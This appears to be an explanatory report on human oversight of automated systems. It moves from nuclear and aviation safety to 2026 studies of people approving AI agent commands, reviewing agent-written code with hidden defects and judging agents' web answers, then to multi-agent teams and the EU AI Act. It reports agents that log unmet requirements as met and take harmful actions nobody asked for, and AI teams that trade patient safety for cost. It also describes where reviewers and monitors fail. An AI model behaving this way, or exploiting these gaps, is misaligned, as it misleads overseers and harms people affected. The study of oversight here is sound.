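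Adding a safeguard can make such a system more complex, because the safeguard is another part that can fail or affect the rest. The Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit had metal plates added as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Cockpit warnings can interact too. On Helios flight 522, the cabin altitude horn worked as designed, but it sounded the same as the takeoff warning.

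Perrow also thought the people who run these systems have contradictory needs. They need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but rehearsed, centrally planned responses when events move fast. He doubted that an organisation could provide both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations come close. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that carrier crews followed a strict hierarchy and detailed procedures in routine work. When flying became intense, authority moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw danger. Crews also trained constantly and watched each other's work.

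These organisations try to learn from small failures before they combine. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2001) describes a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day. An airline that wants pilots to report skipped checks and unstable landings needs them to expect a similar response.

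The studies show that an organisation can combine strict procedures with local judgement, but not that doing so makes accidents impossible. The researchers chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. Few companies can afford as many people or as much training as an aircraft carrier. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the US nuclear weapons system, which had also avoided a catastrophic accident, and found a history of dangerous near misses. Some involved safeguards that interacted in unexpected ways. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than the more optimistic theory.

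Airline safety has nevertheless improved as aircraft have gained more automation and warnings. IATA reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016, so the later figure of one per 5.6 million is a fall of more than a third. This counts against the idea that added safeguards generally make flying more dangerous, but it is compatible with Perrow's narrower point. A safeguard can cause a few accidents while preventing many more, and the overall rate combines both effects.

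## Reviewing the work of an AI system

A growing number of people check work done by AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by editing files, running commands or searching the web. The person who set the task may have to approve individual actions before the agent takes them, judge the finished work, or step in when something goes wrong. Experiments published in 2026 measured how well people do the first two, but there is much less evidence about stepping in.

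### Approving single actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review such requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

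Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. About 17 per cent blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent of testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. A vigilance decrement, the rarity of dangerous commands and growing trust in the agent could each have contributed to the fall, and the study cannot separate their effects. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. But tiredness cannot be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

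Anthropic ran an automated check on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and the share it blocked did not fall as sessions went on. Testers had approved 800 of those 937. They stopped only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

If the testers' misses had been independent of the automated check's, the testers should have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They blocked six. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so some commands were probably harder for both the software and the people to recognise as dangerous. This is the same problem of dependent checks that the pilots had, except that one of the checkers here was a program.

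The testers were not working on their own code, and developers might read requests more carefully when their own projects are at risk. However, people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers.

Its figures from ordinary use show that developers working on their own projects approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That number proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful person might approve just as many. The figures on skipped requests are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. Like the pilots who merged the flow with the checklist,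 these users were avoiding a check that almost never turned anything up.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so people evidently read some of what an agent puts in front of them. But there is more to disagree with in a plan, and developers may reject one because they would rather organise the program differently. The figure therefore does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

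### Judging finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with code that an agent has finished. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, were each given six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one that passed the tests despite a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

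The reviewers fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

People had checked the work, and the researchers traced how far the checking got in all 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

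| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.

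In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example did not expose this defect because it gave the right answer every time. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that revealed a defect but did not realize what it meant.

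People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 per cent compared with 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so it may be hard to detect poor reviewing with a sensor.

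Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The improvement in the second round is harder to explain. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One said that an unexpected failure made him suspect a trap, so he checked more thoroughly. In both rounds, participants made some extra check on about 91 per cent of tasks, but in the second they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Every participant got the feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or simply from practice.

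A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with failing tests, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

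Success rates ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The work was also short and artificial, and one participant said he would have checked more if the tasks had felt important.

### Judging an answer from the agent's record

Reviewers can run code, but when an agent has gathered information from the web, they often have only the answer and a record of how the agent got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

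In the first study, participants set the agent to work on three errands at once. The agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts and the recipe collection wrong in five of ten. The hardest errand was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Many participants found the log too long and repetitive to use.

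The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Participants saw different questions with each summary, so question difficulty may explain part of the difference.

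Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and it usually was. The agent had visited sensible websites in a sensible order but made a mistake within one of the steps, which the summary of the steps did not show.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users would. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the log. Judging by the published averages, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

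People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271. But among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These groups were tiny, and the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to the higher confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent's own log recorded it as met, even when the log was wrong.

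### Stepping in

Participants in the first of these studies wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. This is much of the appeal of an agent, but it means that whether users step in depends on luck or a good alert. The aquarium charged residents of Washington state a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed, one because the program had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for residents' prices, but the agent did not satisfy both requests.

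Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony applies to people who oversee agents too. An agent may also produce plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own lapses.

Review is also harder when there are more agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as a concern that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that failures by agents are a distinctive risk because people have fewer opportunities to step in.

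These arguments are plausible, but they do not measure how well people intervene. An experimenter could let an agent run for an hour, make it go wrong at a known moment, and record how long the person takes to stop it and whether they can repair the damage. Some participants could watch throughout, while others return only when an alert sounds.

The coding tasks in which the supplied tests failed come closest to such a test. Participants readily identified those faults, but a comment beside the failed test described the problem. The Helios crew had far less help, because their warning horn had two possible meanings.

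### How far the cockpit comparison holds

Several of these lapses look like ones that pilots make.

| Reviewing an AI system | In the cockpit |
|---|---|
| Approving a dangerous command after many harmless ones | Answering "closed" when a cargo door is open |
| Running the supplied example again | Answering "set" after checking only part of the panel |
| Producing output that reveals a defect without seeing what it means | Looking at a mode label without working out its effect |
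| Relying on a tick that comes from the agent's own log | Relying on an electronic checklist instead of the instruments |

Similar behaviour can have different causes, though, and the two jobs differ in ways that matter.

A pilot reading a checklist knows which item to check and what the right answer is, but the person reviewing the billing program had no list of possible defects and had to think of refunds himself. Better wording or stricter discipline would not have made him think of them. His task was more like monitoring the flight path, so the research on teaching pilots to think ahead may be more useful to AI reviewers than the research on reading checklists.

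Pilots can also do the job they are checking. Airlines select them, train them and test them in simulators before letting them monitor a landing. But anyone can ask an agent for a program they could not have written. One participant in the coding study said he understood the expected output but not all of the code, so he accepted the code and ran the tests.

In other respects, the person reviewing an AI system's work has the easier job. An aircraft on approach keeps descending while the crew thinks, but most software can be paused. The reviewer can stop the agent, run the program on a new example, look up a fact elsewhere or have the task done again. Having time for these checks helps only if something prompts the reviewer to use it. The participants in the coding study had most of these options, but they spent less than six minutes on average on the tasks where the hidden defect survived.

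Running the task again is also a weaker check than it seems. Magentic-UI consistently treated the aquarium's visitors as coming from out of state, apparently because claiming residency required ticking a box. A second run would probably have given the same wrong price, and a reviewer who saw two matching answers would have become more confident in it. Pausing the agent also has limits, since it can't recall a sent message or restore a permanently deleted file.

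Another difference is that autopilots rarely fail, while the agents in these experiments were often wrong, by design or because of their limitations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. As agents improve, they will make fewer errors, but reviewers will also have less reason to expect one. Reviewers will then be more like pilots watching a reliable autopilot, and the effects of complacency and rare targets should grow. A better agent could still make the combined result safer, as the autopilot has.

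### Breast screening

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) is more like checking a cockpit panel than reviewing code. Radiologists have a well-defined question that they can answer without help. The work is also monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes it as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

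The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and gave the radiologists decision support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk.

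*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to a 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

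Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, covering about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the group without AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. These diagnoses matter because they include cancers that screening missed, and because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would have caused no trouble for years.

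The trial shows that radiologists and software together can do at least as well as two radiologists, with much less reading. It does not show how often the radiologists corrected the software's mistakes, which is what a reviewer of AI work has to do. Some of the benefit may have come from the software directing the second radiologist's time towards the images most likely to show cancer.

The same kind of help can also make people miss more. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Working in pairs without AI, they detected 81 per cent of the cancers. With AI, they detected 75 per cent, missing 39 cancers they had found without it and finding 16 they had missed. They also correctly cleared more of the healthy women, 86 per cent compared with 67 per cent without AI.

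The unusual mixture of cases probably explains much of this. When radiologists had read the same examinations during routine screening, they had found 61 per cent of the cancers and cleared 98 per cent of the healthy women. With cancer in half the images, they became much readier to suspect it, as the research on rare targets would predict. The developers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice made the radiologists less ready to raise an alarm. A hospital or company therefore needs to test reviewers with the mixture of cases they will meet in their work.

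### What might help reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 possible remedies, including compulsory breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit when the work is approved. Most are proposals based on research into other kinds of automation, though some have more direct evidence.

Asking for approval less often should help a little, since testers blocked more dangerous commands early in a session. But even then they blocked only 17 per cent of them, so most of any benefit would have to come from making each decision matter more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent complete a logical unit of work and present the changes together, and reserving approval for consequential steps.

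The high rejection rate for plans gives this idea some support. An experimenter could test it properly by putting the same dangerous step in a single command for some people and in a plan for others. Reviewing a plan, however carefully, would not catch an agent's departures from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

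Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure how well reviewers perform, as they do for baggage screeners, but it is less clear that they make reviewers better. Participants in the coding study improved after they saw their results, but the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct solution. If that is typical, an employer would have to plant errors very often and remove every one before the work went into use. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job better.

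In the 35 coding tasks where participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, they fixed it 26 times. In the other 36, they fixed it twice. This is partly true by definition, because it is hard to fix a defect without evidence of it, but it also shows that participants lacked this evidence in most of the tasks where the defect went unfixed. To get evidence separate from the agent's answer, a reviewer could write down the expected result before seeing that answer, or build a test from the original requirements. Asking the same agent whether its work is correct gives much weaker evidence, because whatever caused the mistake may also affect the check.

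Breast screening offers a good example of keeping evidence separate. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so a low risk score could not discourage them from flagging a case. If the score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed the conventional one.

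Automated checks have the best results for approving single actions. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It looked for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that were at least as serious as deleting data from a live database. These appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

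An automated check is less useful when nobody has specified what could go wrong. In the coding study, the supplied tests missed all the hidden defects, and several people took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct," one of them said. It would help if a passing test came with a statement of what it had not covered. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that these reviews need to be rare and deliberate, because a person who has just approved 50 routine requests is unlikely to give the next one much thought.

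The experiments on human reviewers did not test the effect of making a named person responsible. The most relevant evidence comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, and one agent can review another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

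The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

A single agent generally chose a safer balance than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the two least capable. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Neither a model's ability nor its good behaviour when working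 alone predicted how a team would do.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between one agent and a team. The link was weaker for news recommendations. Another AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts. It was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it was instructed to rely only on quoted evidence.

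Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat did not reliably close it either. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent also became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The lead seemed to help by making sure that someone tested the whole program, while the specification seemed to make each agent's choices more cautious.

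All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, so other models may behave differently. Still, the results resemble those for people. Nurses and pairs of students also gained less from a second checker than one might expect. The results suggest that whoever is responsible needs to cover the whole system and have the power to change it. But a human safety lead could still become bored or complacent. Anthropic's 1,053 testers each decided alone whether to approve the dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

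### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the way it is used. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

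- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards. Most systems on the market before their start date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

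The list covers the abilities reviewers must have for all three parts of their job, but it sets no standard for how often they should succeed. A company could explain automation bias to its reviewers and give them a stop button without finding out whether they notice errors. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since training about automation bias did not help participants in Skitka and colleagues' experiment notice more events.

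Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. The word "separately" matters because nurses gained little from second checks that began with the first nurse's answer. But the article does not require the second person to decide before learning what the first concluded, and both will usually look at the same match from the same system.
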